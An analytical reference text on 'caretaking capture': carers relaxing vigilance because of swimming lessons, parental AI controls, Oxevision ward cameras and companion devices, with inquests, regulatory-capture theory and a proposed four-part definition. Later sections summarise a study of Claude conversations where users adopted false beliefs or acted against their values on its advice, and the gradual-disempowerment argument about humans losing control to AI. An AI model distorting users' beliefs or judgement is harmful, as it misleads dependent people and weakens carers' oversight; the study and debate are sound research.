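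About 69% of the parents dropped out before the last survey, which left roughly 120. The children also grew eight months older, which might have led parents to relax somewhat even without lessons. Progress updates also seem to matter. According to *Building the Foundation of Aquatic Literacy in 4–6 Years-Old Children*, parents who received regular updates on their child's progress became less watchful in their attitudes, but those with experience of a near-drowning stayed watchful with or without updates.

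In *Caregiver water safety knowledge and views of toddler water competency*, 36% of caregivers agreed that toddlers need to be watched less closely in a pool after swimming lessons, while 47% disagreed. Flotation devices may have a similar effect, since *Impact of caregiver swimming capability on perceptions of swimming pool supervision* suggests that US caregivers see less need to stay within arm's reach of a toddler who has one.

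Caregivers who thought their toddlers had more water skills also reported less attentive supervision, according to *Predictors of swimming pool supervision for caregivers of toddlers*. Most of them said they gave a swimming toddler their full attention, but many were also willing to talk on the phone or grill food at the same time.

All these results rely on caregivers' own reports, and none of the researchers measured how closely caregivers watched children at a pool. It is also reasonable for caregivers to relax somewhat once a child can swim, because the child is safer, but ten weekly lessons don't make a two-year-old safe in deep water.

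#### Parents' trust in medical robots

In *Pediatric Robotics and Ethics* (2017), Borenstein, Howard and Wagner argue that parents who trust a medical robot too much might monitor their child's treatment less. They also think that expecting parents to monitor constantly at home is impractical, because it could make the robot too burdensome to use. This point is close to the Sharkeys' second premise.

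The same researchers then surveyed 97 parents of children with movement disabilities about robotic exoskeletons, powered frames that help the wearer move, for *Overtrust of Pediatric Health-Care Robots* (2018). About 53% would typically trust their child to handle a risky situation, such as climbing stairs, while wearing one, and 9% would trust the child completely. However, the exoskeletons of the time could help only with slow walking under controlled conditions.

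This is weak evidence about supervision. Borenstein and colleagues asked about trust in the child, but didn't ask the same question about the child without an exoskeleton, or how closely parents would watch. The sample is also odd. The researchers advertised in Facebook groups and expected to wait weeks, but had enough replies in two days. Three-quarters of the parents said their child had already used an exoskeleton, though the researchers describe access as expensive. They couldn't rule out that some people had answered more than once.

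*Trust and pediatric exoskeletons* (2020) reports that parents were less concerned than clinicians about children using exoskeletons outside the clinic. Parents may trust the device too much, but they may also know their own child's abilities better than clinicians do.

#### Parents who kept watching

Parents at a children's hospital in Liverpool described a very different attitude. The hospital had introduced DETECT, a system in which staff enter a child's vital signs on a handheld device. Software calculates the risk that the child is deteriorating and prompts staff to act. Saron, Carter and colleagues (2022) interviewed 36 parents for *Parents' experiences and perceptions*, including 19 whose child had become critically unwell during the stay.

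The parents welcomed the technology but kept watching for themselves. They looked at the child's colour, how hard he was working to breathe, and whether he was still "happy and cheeky". None thought looking out for the child was solely the staff's job. Saron and colleagues describe them as "not relying on the technology", although some used the numbers and alarms on the bedside monitors.

These parents had good reasons to stay alert. Their children were ill enough to be in hospital, and some parents stayed with them up to 24 hours a day. DETECT sent its alerts to staff, so parents had no alerts of their own to wait for. Having few other tasks probably also helped, as in the cockpit experiment.

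The interviews suggest that people can accept a monitoring system and still keep watch themselves, at least for the length of a hospital stay, although they don't prove that the parents watched as well as they said.

### Handing over the watching

A parent who lets a chatbot take her place in a conversation with her child, and then relies on parental controls, also lets a company watch the conversation for her. The parents Oh and colleagues interviewed wanted time limits, content filters, regular summaries, and alerts if a child left the agreed story or showed unusually strong feelings. One father said, "If you can't be there as a parent, you gotta have strong controls".

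Parental controls may also lead parents to allow more use. In the Lurie Children's survey, 74% of parents said they would be more open to their child using AI if controls were in place. A control that works could leave a child worse off if his parents check less and let him use the chatbot more because of it.

Suppose ten serious problems come up in a child's conversations over a year. His mother would notice 40% of them by checking, and an alert would catch 50%, regardless of which ones she noticed.

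| Arrangement | Problems | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother checks, no alert | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Mother checks, with alert | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Alert only | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Alert only, twice as much use | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The alert helps a great deal if she keeps checking. If she stops, her son is still slightly better off than without it. But if his chatbot use also rises by more than 20%, more problems go unnoticed than before she had the alert. If the alert caught less than 40% of problems, he would be worse off as soon as she stopped checking, even if his chatbot use stayed the same.

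These numbers are invented, and a parent can't easily find out the real ones. Lurie Children's and Oh et al. both asked parents what they wanted from controls, but neither tested whether any controls work. To judge a distress alert, a parent would need to know what share of real crises it catches, how many of its alerts are false, and how quickly they arrive. A company can learn about false alerts by asking the parents who receive them. Missed crises are harder to count because they leave no alert to follow up.

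OpenAI's alert for teenagers' accounts also depends on people. Software flags possible cases of acute distress, and a small team reviews them before the company contacts parents. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 teenagers are in acute distress. If the software flags nine of them and 1% of the others, the team receives about 109 cases, of which only nine, or about 8%, are real. In some laboratory studies, untrained people missed at least 40% of targets this rare. If the reviewers did equally badly, the company would contact the parents of only about five of the ten teenagers. Trained reviewers with time to read a conversation carefully should do better, but parents can't tell whether those reviewers have become tired or careless.

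An alert also covers only some of the children and problems a parent might worry about. OpenAI's alert wouldn't help a four-year-old on his mother's phone, and it isn't designed to report that a 14-year-old has stopped confiding in his friends and asks a chatbot for advice every night. Parents who don't know their teenager uses a chatbot won't set up its alerts.

A weekly summary with the message that all is well might also make parents less watchful, as updates on swimming progress seem to have done. Relaxing would be reasonable if the summary reliably included anything seriously wrong, but a parent who never reads the conversations can't check whether it does.

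More monitoring can sometimes harm a child. Sharkey and Sharkey point out that a child who confides in a robot may think she is talking privately to a friend. If she describes abuse by her parents, alerting them could put her in more danger.

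## Patients and older people: when a monitoring system replaces the check

On an English mental health ward, doctors decide how often staff must check each patient, whereas parents decide for themselves how often to look in on a child. Some patients need a check every hour, and others need constant watching. Staff record each check, so if something goes wrong, an investigator can compare what they did with what they should have done.

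About half of England's mental health trusts, the public bodies that run these wards, have also used a camera system called Oxevision to monitor patients who are alone in their rooms. The system has come up at several inquests, and campaigners and a coroner have raised the possibility that some staff looked at a screen instead of the patient.

### How Oxevision works

BBC News' *Grave concerns over patient safety system in mental health units* describes a white box containing an infrared camera near the bedroom ceiling. The software works out a patient's pulse from "micro-blushes", changes in the skin too slight for the eye to see, and the breathing rate from the rise and fall of the chest. It also tracks the patient's location and can show staff up to 15 seconds of video. Alerts go to a monitor in the ward office and to portable tablets. One alert sounds when a patient has been in the bathroom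 for more than three minutes, and staff must then check in person.

The readings can be about as good as those staff take, but only in the right conditions. Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, two Oxford statisticians, reviewed 45 papers about the system for the Lampard Inquiry (2026), the public inquiry into mental health deaths in Essex. They said that the patient has to keep still, that tattoos can interfere, and that the good results came from people with a limited range of skin tones. An accurate pulse reading also doesn't show whether a patient has been crying.

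Trusts therefore require staff to use the system in addition to their usual checks. Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust (2026) told a coroner that the system "must not replace in-person observations or therapeutic engagement". North East London's trust described it as a "safety net" between the required observations, according to the Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026).

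If staff keep to this rule, patients get as much human attention as before, and the camera may catch something between visits. But a nurse who is behind with her rounds can see on a tablet that the patient down the corridor is breathing, and visiting him will put her further behind.

### Two inquests

Sonia Hayes, the area coroner for Essex, wrote to the Essex trust after the deaths of two teenagers in its care. Coroners in England must write to an organisation when they think it could prevent further deaths.

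Staff found Morgan-Rose Hart unresponsive in a bathroom at 16:20 on 6 July 2022. Patient Safety Learning and Doughty Street Chambers' *Morgan-Rose Hart* both report that staff were supposed to check on her every hour, but that nobody had seen her in person since about 14:06 and later entries in her records were false. The monitoring system had raised a bathroom alert for her at about 15:31. Somebody reset it, and she remained unobserved for about 50 minutes. The trust never established who reset the alert, partly because staff borrowed each other's security passes.

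Doughty Street Chambers reports that staff mainly used Oxevision for observations, against the trust's policy, and that most had no training in it. The coroner was more cautious and thought the records should have raised a concern that some staff "may have been using" Oxevision instead of face-to-face observations (quoted in the reply by Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust, 2024).

If staff thought the camera was enough, relying on the system might explain why they missed the hourly checks that afternoon. But it doesn't explain why nobody went to check the bathroom when the alert sounded, because someone who trusted the alert would have gone.

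The trust has since changed the alert so that it repeats every three minutes until the patient leaves the bathroom. It also renamed "mute alert" as "reset alert". With the new setting, staff would have received about 16 more alerts before they found her.

Elise Sebastian, 16, was a patient on a children's unit in Colchester where the trust was piloting Oxevision. Staff found her unresponsive in her bedroom on 17 April 2021, and she died in hospital two days later. BBC News' *Alert muted before teen died at unit, inquest told* reported from the inquest that staff had muted an alarm and that she was alone for 28 minutes. *Elise Sebastian* (Hayes, 2026) differs on both points. It reports that witnesses disagreed about whether anyone could mute the monitor or turn it down, although a doctor had turned it down on another occasion. The system's images showed Elise going into her bedroom alone at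 about 18:10, and staff found her at about 18:29. Someone should have been watching her constantly while she was in that room.

Her records for that hour were also false. An entry for 18:20 placed her in the communal area when she was in her bedroom. Anyone who had looked round the communal area, or at a working bedroom camera, would have known this was wrong, so it looks as though someone skipped the check rather than doing it by camera.

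The staff member assigned to observations had about 66 to do within an hour, or one every 55 seconds. The jury found that poorly conducted observations, caused by short staffing and false records, were one of two main factors that probably caused her death. The other was that she could get into her room, which was in an isolated part of the ward. It also found that neglect contributed.

Staff couldn't have relied on the camera safely, because the ward's Wi-Fi was poor and the system wasn't working properly. Managers had asked for someone to watch the fixed monitor until this was solved, but nobody on the ward did. The managers also expected incident reports about the faults and didn't ask why none arrived. Bainbridge warned that somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. In this case people had noticed, but the ward still didn't have a reliable alarm or anyone watching in its place.

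### Evidence from staff and other trusts

In October 2025 Zephan Trent, the Essex trust's director of strategy and digital systems, gave evidence about Oxevision to the Lampard Inquiry (*Transcript of Hearing 14 October 2025*, 2025). BBC News' *Trust admits 'possible' misuse of monitoring system* reports that he conceded staff could misuse the system but said training had improved. The campaign group Stop Oxevision made the stronger charge that staff had relied on it too much. The trust has changed how it uses the system since the two deaths. BBC News' *Inquiry 'extremely dissatisfied' with health trust* reports that the trust told the inquiry about these "very substantial changes" at very short notice.

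Ward staff gave more specific evidence in July 2026. Beverly Switzer, a healthcare assistant, confirmed to the Lampard Inquiry that she had used Oxevision to carry out level 2 observations, which are checks at set intervals. Her only training came from another assistant who showed her how it worked, and she couldn't recall receiving the trust's written procedure. This is direct evidence that at least one person used the camera in place of a visit, possibly without knowing that she shouldn't.

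Use of the system can also spread beyond its original purpose. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys, a trust in the north of England, meant it for vital signs and alerts at night, but usage reports from 2024 showed staff were also using it during the day. The trust's witness said this no longer happens.

Trusts that have considered much the same technology now differ widely.

| Trust | Position by mid-2026 |
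|---|---|
| North East London | Has removed it from most wards, but keeps it on by default in seclusion rooms and emergency assessment suites |
| Oxford Health | Has it in 25 of 26 mental health wards, normally switched off until the patient consents |
| East London | Uses it in 13 wards, only in seclusion areas |
| Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys | Uses it, but is reviewing whether to continue |
| Leicestershire | Tried it and decided against it |
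| South London and Maudsley | Stopped in 2022, when the rooms that had it went out of use |

North East London's review, completed in July 2025, recommended ending use of the monitoring system in all patient bedrooms. The reviewers found too little evidence that the system achieved its aims, doubted that patients had freely consented, and worried about its effect on safety and on relationships between patients and staff. They also wanted to phase it out of seclusion rooms, where staff isolate very disturbed patients, but the trust later decided it was useful there for checking vital signs.

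Oxford Health and Leicestershire seem to have reached opposite decisions on similarly thin evidence. Oxford Health reported generally positive feedback from staff and patients, but its analysis of the benefits was limited, partly because the trust had lost access to some of its clinical records systems. Leicestershire already had other technology for some of the same purposes, and also thought the evidence inadequate.

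The inquiry planned to return to Oxevision in October 2026, after which its chair would consider whether to make interim recommendations.

### The case for the cameras

Laura Cozens, who spoke for the manufacturer, LIO (formerly Oxehealth), told the inquiry about 1,774 incidents in which the system had helped staff respond to a patient who might otherwise have come to serious harm. Some of these patients may well be alive because of it. But the count doesn't include emergencies that the system missed or alerts that nobody answered, and staff might have discovered some of the incidents without it. Inquests have the opposite limitation, because they begin with a death and so leave out the patients whom staff reached in time.

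Donnelly and Christodoulou found no randomised trial of Oxevision on mental health wards. Most of the patient safety studies they described compared the same wards before and after installation. About a third of the papers involved a conflict of interest, usually a link with the manufacturer. Donnelly pointed out that companies often take part in good medical research, provided there are safeguards against bias.

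Ndebele and colleagues used one of the better designs in 2024, comparing one men's and one women's ward that had the system with control wards that didn't. They reported a 44% relative reduction in self-harm in bedrooms. However, the rate on the wards with cameras fell by only 22%, which could be due to chance. The larger figure depends on an increase in the control wards. Their rate must have risen by about 39% for a fall to 78% of the old level to count as a 44% relative reduction.

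Nobody has explained that rise. If the wards were alike, self-harm would also have risen on the camera wards had the cameras not been installed, and 44% is the right estimate. But with so few wards, a handful of very unwell patients could have caused the increase. Donnelly said she would have been much more impressed by the same pattern across many wards.

A later analysis by Kekic and colleagues combined incident reports from six trusts and found what they called "a promising association" between the system and fewer safety incidents. A journal had retracted the first version because some authors hadn't declared their jobs at Oxehealth in the conflicts of interest section, though they had listed the company as their employer elsewhere in the paper. The lead author objected to the retraction. A more serious weakness is that the method assumes the system has the same effect everywhere, and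 Kekic and colleagues didn't formally test that assumption.

In 2024, Griffiths and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of surveillance technology on mental health wards and found insufficient evidence that it improved safety or cut costs. Donnelly and Christodoulou, however, found "low to moderate support" for the idea that Oxevision might improve some safety outcomes.

#### Where the savings come from

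The financial case for Oxevision depends largely on staff doing less watching. Malcolm and colleagues, whose institute had funding from the manufacturer, built two economic models of the system. In the first, they assumed it cut the hours of one-to-one observation on acute adult wards by 20%. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 36% reduction to a 13% increase, so the data didn't establish that the hours fell. The second model, for psychiatric intensive care, predicted savings of about £72,000 a year for an average ward. Without the uncertain reduction in one-to-one observation, the predicted savings dropped to £1,140.

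These savings are hard to reconcile with the rule that cameras don't replace people. One innocent explanation is that a ward with fewer assaults and injuries may need less one-to-one observation. But doctors might also order less of it because they know a camera is there. The camera would then have replaced some checks even if staff carried out every check required of them, and an inquest that looked only at whether staff followed the rules would find nothing wrong.

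### Did the technology cause the lapses?

Staff also miss checks for reasons unrelated to cameras. Witnesses at the Lampard Inquiry described staff shortages that made it impossible to see every patient on time. They also described staff writing up observations late and copying earlier entries. The only clear benefit one ward manager could see in Oxevision was that it made records harder to fill in afterwards. In Elise Sebastian's case, its images did expose the false entries, although the trust's own investigators failed to notice.

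To show that the technology makes staff skip checks, researchers need to know how many they would have skipped without it. A randomised trial could install cameras on some wards immediately and on others a year later, then compare the share of in-person checks that staff completed on time. Both groups would need the same independent record of checks, such as corridor cameras or door sensors. If the researchers relied on Oxevision's own images, they might find more missed checks on the wards that had it because missed checks were easier to detect there.

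Suppose staff complete 80% of checks on time before the trial, and a year later they complete 78% on time on wards without Oxevision and 65% on wards with it. Then the system has probably lowered the on-time rate by about 13 percentage points.

Visits might drop if nurses relied on the screen, or if managers cut staff because they expected the cameras to save time, so the trial would have to record staffing on every ward. It would also have to count injuries and ask patients about their care, because a camera could catch more emergencies than the lost visits would have but leave patients with less company.

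A cheaper test would be to count staff visits to patients while the system is down. If staff normally use the camera for some checks, they should visit more often then. But managers may order extra visits during a fault, so researchers would have to separate those from the visits staff made on their own initiative.

Without such a comparison, we can conclude from Switzer's evidence and the Hart inquest only that some staff probably used the camera in place of visits. We can't tell how common this was, or how many of those visits staff would have made on an understaffed ward without a camera.

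### Falls and night checks

Monitoring systems for older people often have the narrower purpose of preventing falls or getting help quickly after one. Wright and Singh studied Oxevision on two dementia wards in one English hospital. They compared the 12 months before installation with the 22 months after and found fewer falls at night and fewer trips to the emergency department after installation.

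Wright and Singh also reported one of the few direct measurements of how much staff watch older patients once a monitoring system is in place. Hours of enhanced observation, in which a member of staff stays with one patient, fell by 71%. But the hospital changed its policy during the study, so they didn't analyse the fall in hours further.

If the cameras caused both results, patients needed far less observation and were safer as well. But the policy change could explain the drop in observation, and a different mix of patients could explain the drop in falls. Wright and Singh counted only falls in bedrooms at night, so they couldn't tell whether patients fell more often elsewhere or during the day, when fewer staff may have been beside them.

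Checking on patients less often at night can be better care in itself. Oxford Health acknowledged in its procedure for the system that observations may disturb patients' sleep and harm their relationship with staff. An 86-year-old woman who sleeps lightly may be glad if nobody opens her door at two in the morning. Donnelly made a similar point about one-to-one observation, but added that patients who go longer without seeing anyone might feel that staff aren't looking after them properly.

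A night visit in a care home also has more than one purpose. The care worker may go in to check that a resident is breathing and in bed, and find that his sheets are wet or he can't reach his water. With hourly visits, a problem that starts at a random moment lasts 30 minutes on average before someone comes. If the home installs a camera and cuts the visits to one every four hours, the average wait rises to two hours for problems the camera can't detect. A resident with dementia may not think to press the call button, and may not remember by morning that he was cold.

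### Companion devices and family visits

Families face a similar choice when they buy a companion device, such as a speaker that chats with an older person and reminds her to take her pills. Suppose a man rings his mother every morning to make sure she is up. The device sends him a message once she has spoken to it, so he starts ringing only twice a week. He still knows every day that she is up, but on the days he doesn't ring, he can't notice if she sounds breathless and she misses a conversation with him.

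We don't know how often this happens. The device could also improve their contact, because a son who no longer has to ask about pills can talk about something else. Some families may visit more if the device alerts them to a problem they would otherwise have missed.

Comparing families who have a monitoring device with families who don't wouldn't show whether the device leads them to visit or call less. People may buy one because visiting has become difficult, perhaps after a move or a new job, and their visits would have dropped anyway. In a fairer study, researchers would recruit families who all want a device, give it to half of them at random, and have the others wait six months. They would count calls from phone records, since people may not remember how often they used to call. They should also ask the older people whether they see less of their children, and whether they mind.

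### Alarm fatigue

Carers can also develop alarm fatigue, which is in one sense the opposite of complacency. After hearing many alarms that turn out not to matter, they begin to answer them slowly or not at all.

Dawn Low, who worked on one of the Essex trust's wards, told the Lampard Inquiry that her colleagues seemed to be "carrying on and ignoring" Oxevision, and that "the noise was constant". She had worked several shifts before she learned what the system was, so some of her colleagues may have ignored it because nobody had explained it to them, rather than because they were tired of it.

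The three-minute bathroom alert can easily produce many false alarms. Suppose a ward has 20 patients, and each spends more than three minutes in the bathroom five times a day. That makes 100 alerts a day, or 36,500 a year. If two of the year's alerts are emergencies, a nurse who answers every alert will find an average of one emergency per 18,250 trips.

She should still go. Malcolm and colleagues put the cost of night-time observation at £30 an hour, so a one-minute check costs about 50p and finding each emergency costs about £9,000, which is very little if it saves a life. But the checks would also take 100 minutes of staff time a day, and after a few thousand that found nothing wrong, anyone would find it hard to keep hurrying.

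Changing the alert doesn't remove the difficulty. The Essex trust's repeating alert makes staff less likely to reset an alarm and forget about it, but a patient who takes a 20-minute shower now sets off six alerts instead of one. If the first alert came after ten minutes, there would be far fewer alerts, but help would come seven minutes later in an emergency.

Alarm fatigue might explain why somebody reset Morgan-Rose Hart's alert and nobody went to her. The person who reset it might also have assumed that a colleague was on the way. There is no way to tell, because the trust couldn't identify that person.

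Jill Archibald, a consultant nurse who advised the inquiry, said that in her experience Oxevision works only if a staff member is assigned to carry the tablet and answer its alerts. "You almost have to put Oxevision on observations," she said. She valued what it showed her about patients alone in their rooms, but said it had added work rather than saved time. If her experience is typical, a trust that cut staff to pay for the system would have fewer people to answer its alerts.

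## What would count as capture

"Caretaking capture" has no settled definition, but "capture" suggests something harder to undo than a single lapse. The word comes from the study of government, where it means roughly that an industry has come to control the agency that should regulate it. Researchers in that field have argued for decades about how to tell real capture from suspected capture, so their definitions are a useful place to start.

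### Capture in government

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that an industry usually acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. Governments can do things for a company that it can't easily do for itself, such as keep out competitors. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let any new trunk airline start since the board was created in 1938. Almost everyone who writes about regulatory capture now cites Stigler, but he never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

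His evidence only weakly supported his thesis. He found that in the early 1930s, US states with longer railway journeys allowed heavier trucks. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances, so he inferred that the railways had obtained strict weight limits wherever trucks threatened them. But the states with longer journeys may have been less populated, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people on empty roads.

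Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that people diagnose capture far too readily, and they set a stricter test. Anyone who alleges it should:

1. say what the public interest is, in terms specific enough that critics could show the account to be wrong;
2. show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. show that the industry intended this, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

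In a famous 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that regulated railways, because he expected the commission enforcing it to increasingly adopt the railways' view. The letter shows only that one lawyer expected capture, although scholars have often quoted it as proof that capture occurred.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, an industry's influence makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it completely.

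### What carries over to care

The carer is in the regulator's position. She should supervise an AI system and the company that provides it on behalf of a dependant, who has much the same interest in her vigilance as the public has in a regulator's.

Most of the stricter test applies here too. To say that a carer's oversight has failed, we need a standard of good care that doesn't come from the company. We also need evidence that the oversight changed, because an AI system can't have captured a night nurse who never had time to check on her patients. A company's motive isn't enough evidence that families have stopped checking, even if the company may well gain when they trust its product and stop.

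Carpenter and Moss's requirement of intent fits caretaking capture badly. They require it because an industry can benefit from a rule by accident, or because the rule is good for everyone. They accept that they will miss some real cases, since they consider false diagnoses the more common mistake. That is sensible when the next step may be to abolish an agency. But a man whose daughter can no longer tell when his care has gone wrong is in the same danger whether or not a company planned it.

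Intent still matters in deciding how to respond. A company deserves a penalty if it writes soothing summaries so that families will stop checking, but if its summaries are honest and families stop reading them, it needs a better design.

People can also bring capture on themselves. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes two holidaymakers who wouldn't go to the opera because it would add too few steps to their fitness trackers. In value capture, a person takes a simplified measure from outside and lets it dominate her decisions without adapting it to her own life. She may do this knowingly and willingly, and nobody has to intend it. Someone who uses her step count as a rough guide and asks every few months whether it is doing her any good is not a case of value capture.

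Nguyen describes a subtler form of capture that seems especially likely in care. A son may still say, and mean, that he wants his mother to be contented, but he now judges whether she is by the "wellbeing score" in an app.

Green (2026), in *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?*, fears that something similar is happening to whole societies, because technology companies are defining care before the people who give and receive it have had a say. She calls language about dignity and wellbeing "care-washing" when it disguises self-interested conduct. Her evidence is mostly what companies write, such as Anthropic's published hopes that Claude will show genuine care. This shows what the companies would like people to think, but not that any carer has adopted their standard.

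### Four conditions

The following definition is this reference's own. An AI system has captured a caretaking role when all four of these conditions hold:

1. Performance: the system in fact performs the role, whoever holds it in name.
2. Noticing: in her ordinary routine, the carer would not notice a serious failure in time to prevent serious harm.
3. Takeover: even if someone told her about the failure at once, she could not take the role back in time.
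4. Standard: her idea of good care now comes from the system or its provider, so she can't judge the care independently.

The definition doesn't require intent or harm. Whether capture hurts anyone is therefore an empirical question, and people who disagree about the answer can still agree on which cases count as capture.

To measure performance of the caretaking role, researchers could record who does what in an ordinary week, including who first notices that something needs doing. Suppose an AI system reminds an older man to eat, drink and take his pills, and his daughter learns what he needs only from its messages. The system performs most of the role, even if she visits every Sunday.

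To measure whether people notice failures, we have to plant some, and these must be harmless. For example, the system might report that the man had lunch with a friend who died years ago. If his daughter missed ten such errors in a row, we could be 95% confident that she catches fewer than about 26% of them.

An unannounced drill would test whether the daughter can take over from the system. With a nurse standing by, researchers could switch the system off and time how long she takes to work out which pills her father has had and which are due. How quickly she needs to act depends on the failure. She may have a day if the system has stopped reminding him to drink, but only minutes if he has slipped under the water in the bath.

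The standard is the hardest to measure. Researchers could give carers an account of one day's care with a randomly assigned high or low score, presented as the system's, and ask them to rate the care themselves. If the account says a woman ate nothing and spoke to nobody, and carers rate her day as good because the score was 92 out of 100, the score has replaced their judgement. A quicker test is to ask a carer to describe a day on which the score would be high and the care bad. If she can't think of one, she has probably stopped treating the score as a rough guide.

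Noticing and takeover also have to be considered together. A carer who would notice 60% of serious failures in time, and could take over successfully in 60% of those cases, would prevent harm in only 36% of serious failures. Neither rate looks hopeless by itself, but her father would come to harm in most of these failures. There is no obvious threshold for capture, so a study should publish the percentages as well as any verdict.

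A man whose daughter would miss a failure in his care and couldn't step in is in danger whatever she thinks good care is, so one could object that the standard shouldn't be part of the definition. It belongs there because a daughter who still has her own standard can be dissatisfied with the arrangement and look for a way out, while one who judges it only by the company's score has no reason to look.

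### Delegation, complacency, dependence and deskilling

The daughter could have several lesser problems, or none, while an AI system manages her father's medicines.

| | Her situation |
|---|---|
| Delegation | The system does the work. She checks it often enough and could do the job herself tomorrow. |
| Complacency | She checks too rarely, but would recognise a mistake if she looked and could put it right. |
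| Dependence | She would struggle to manage without the system, but still notices when it goes wrong. |
| Deskilling | She has forgotten how to work out the doses. |
| Capture | The system does the work, she would miss a serious failure, she couldn't take over in time, and she judges the care by the system's own measure. |

Complacency and capture can overlap, and a carer who stays complacent long enough may become captured. Unlike a carer who is only complacent, a captured carer still can't do the job even when she has just learned of a mistake.

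Deskilling may not matter. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. They don't consider this disempowering, because those people can still see the world accurately and act on their values. The daughter's forgotten arithmetic is equally harmless if a nearby pharmacist can do it for her in time.

### What 1.5 million conversations show

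Sharma and colleagues studied a related problem they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions go against her values. They used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, they mostly rated the potential for disempowerment, from none to severe.

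The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study. The examples from care are invented.

| Potential for | Severe cases | What it might look like in care |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 1,300 conversations | A chatbot confirms a man's baseless suspicion that the nurse is poisoning his mother. |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 2,100 | A mother lets a chatbot decide whether she is a bad parent. |
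| Action distortion | 1 in 6,000 | A son lets a chatbot make all the decisions about his father's care. |

Mild cases were much more common, at between one in 50 and one in 70. The potential for disempowerment was concentrated in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with about 5% of those about health and wellness and less than 1% of those about software.

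Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real. The user seemed to have adopted a false belief in about one conversation in 2,100, and to have acted against their own values in about one in 5,600, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. They found no cases involving value judgements, but they could detect such a case only if the user said so later in the same conversation.

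Four "amplifying factors" were associated with higher rates of both potential and actual disempowerment: treating the AI as an authority, being attached to it, depending on it, and being in a vulnerable state. Severe vulnerability was the most common, at about one conversation in 300, and the troubles these users described included the strain of caring for someone. An exhausted carer may therefore be more likely than most to rely on an AI's judgement over her own, though the study shows only a correlation.

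Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Those who seemed to have acted against their values gave below-average ratings, but those who had adopted false beliefs gave above-average ones. A survey that asks carers whether they are happy with an AI system could therefore miss the ones who most need help.

According to Anthropic, the users in these cases asked what to do and Claude usually told them, so they weren't passive victims of manipulation. A definition of capture that required Claude or Anthropic to have sought this influence would leave out most of these cases.

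Moderate and severe potential became more common in user-rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. People may have begun to trust Claude with more personal problems, or different people may have started giving ratings.

The rates are rough. The researchers report that over 95% of the AI ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a moderate case rated as severe would still fall within that margin. The study also covers only one company's chatbot and looked at each conversation separately, so it would miss a gradual change such as a mother checking on her son's chatbot a little less each week.

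Even a perfect version of this study wouldn't measure capture, which concerns what people are still able to do, because disempowerment in this sense concerns only what happens to them. Suppose an AI system has looked after a man well for a year. His daughter correctly believes he is well and has done nothing she regrets, so she isn't disempowered. She may still be captured, because she wouldn't notice if the system failed tomorrow and couldn't take over.

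### When whole institutions hand over care

A vigilant daughter can replace the system only if somebody is available to take over its work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how people might lose that option without any AI system trying to seize power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these institutions can't run without human workers, so they have to keep people reasonably well off and respond to some extent to what they want.

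If AI does most of the work, both kinds of influence weaken. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. Once employers expect to automate a job, they also have less reason to train people for it, which makes automation harder to avoid. Weaker human influence in one area spreads to others, because companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could permanently lose the ability to direct its own future as a result.

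They don't discuss care homes, but their argument applies naturally. A home that depends on nurses has to listen when they refuse an unsafe order or threaten to resign. If an AI system replaces most of the nurses, that check disappears. A competing home that keeps a full night staff has to charge more, and may close. Ten years later, any one family could perhaps still find a nurse, but if the system failed everywhere at once, there wouldn't be enough nurses for all of them.

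*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes published online in reply, accepts that these pressures exist but doubts that they would disempower everyone. Even if nobody earned wages, humans would still own the companies and could tax whatever AI systems earned. The few people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep control, and truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were losing it. The notes conclude that the convincing versions of the argument either assume that AI systems are misaligned, meaning they don't pursue what people want, or end with a small group of humans holding most of the power. They estimate that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as those other disasters.

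This is a strong reply to the claim about humanity as a whole, but it offers little comfort to a nursing home resident, because neither she nor her daughter is one of the few people in charge.

Another argument in the notes is that society can respond to a gradual problem as it emerges. In care, this requires someone to measure how well people can still notice failures and take over, because a sector that is losing these abilities may look healthy until people need them. Training new nurses also takes years.

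### Hard cases

A girl with diabetes wears a pump that adjusts her insulin automatically. It does most of what her mother used to do with a meter and a syringe, and her mother might sleep through a failure. But the mother can test the girl's blood with a separate meter, keeps spare insulin in the fridge, and knows how to inject it. The girl's doctor chose the target range. This is delegation, and probably very good care. It would be closer to capture if the mother had never learned to give an injection and judged her daughter's health only by the score in the manufacturer's app.

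A trusted human nanny is a harder case for the definition. Two parents work long hours and wouldn't notice if the nanny were cold to their baby. They have never settled him themselves, so they couldn't easily take over, and they learned from her what good care looks like. They would meet all four conditions if she were an AI system.

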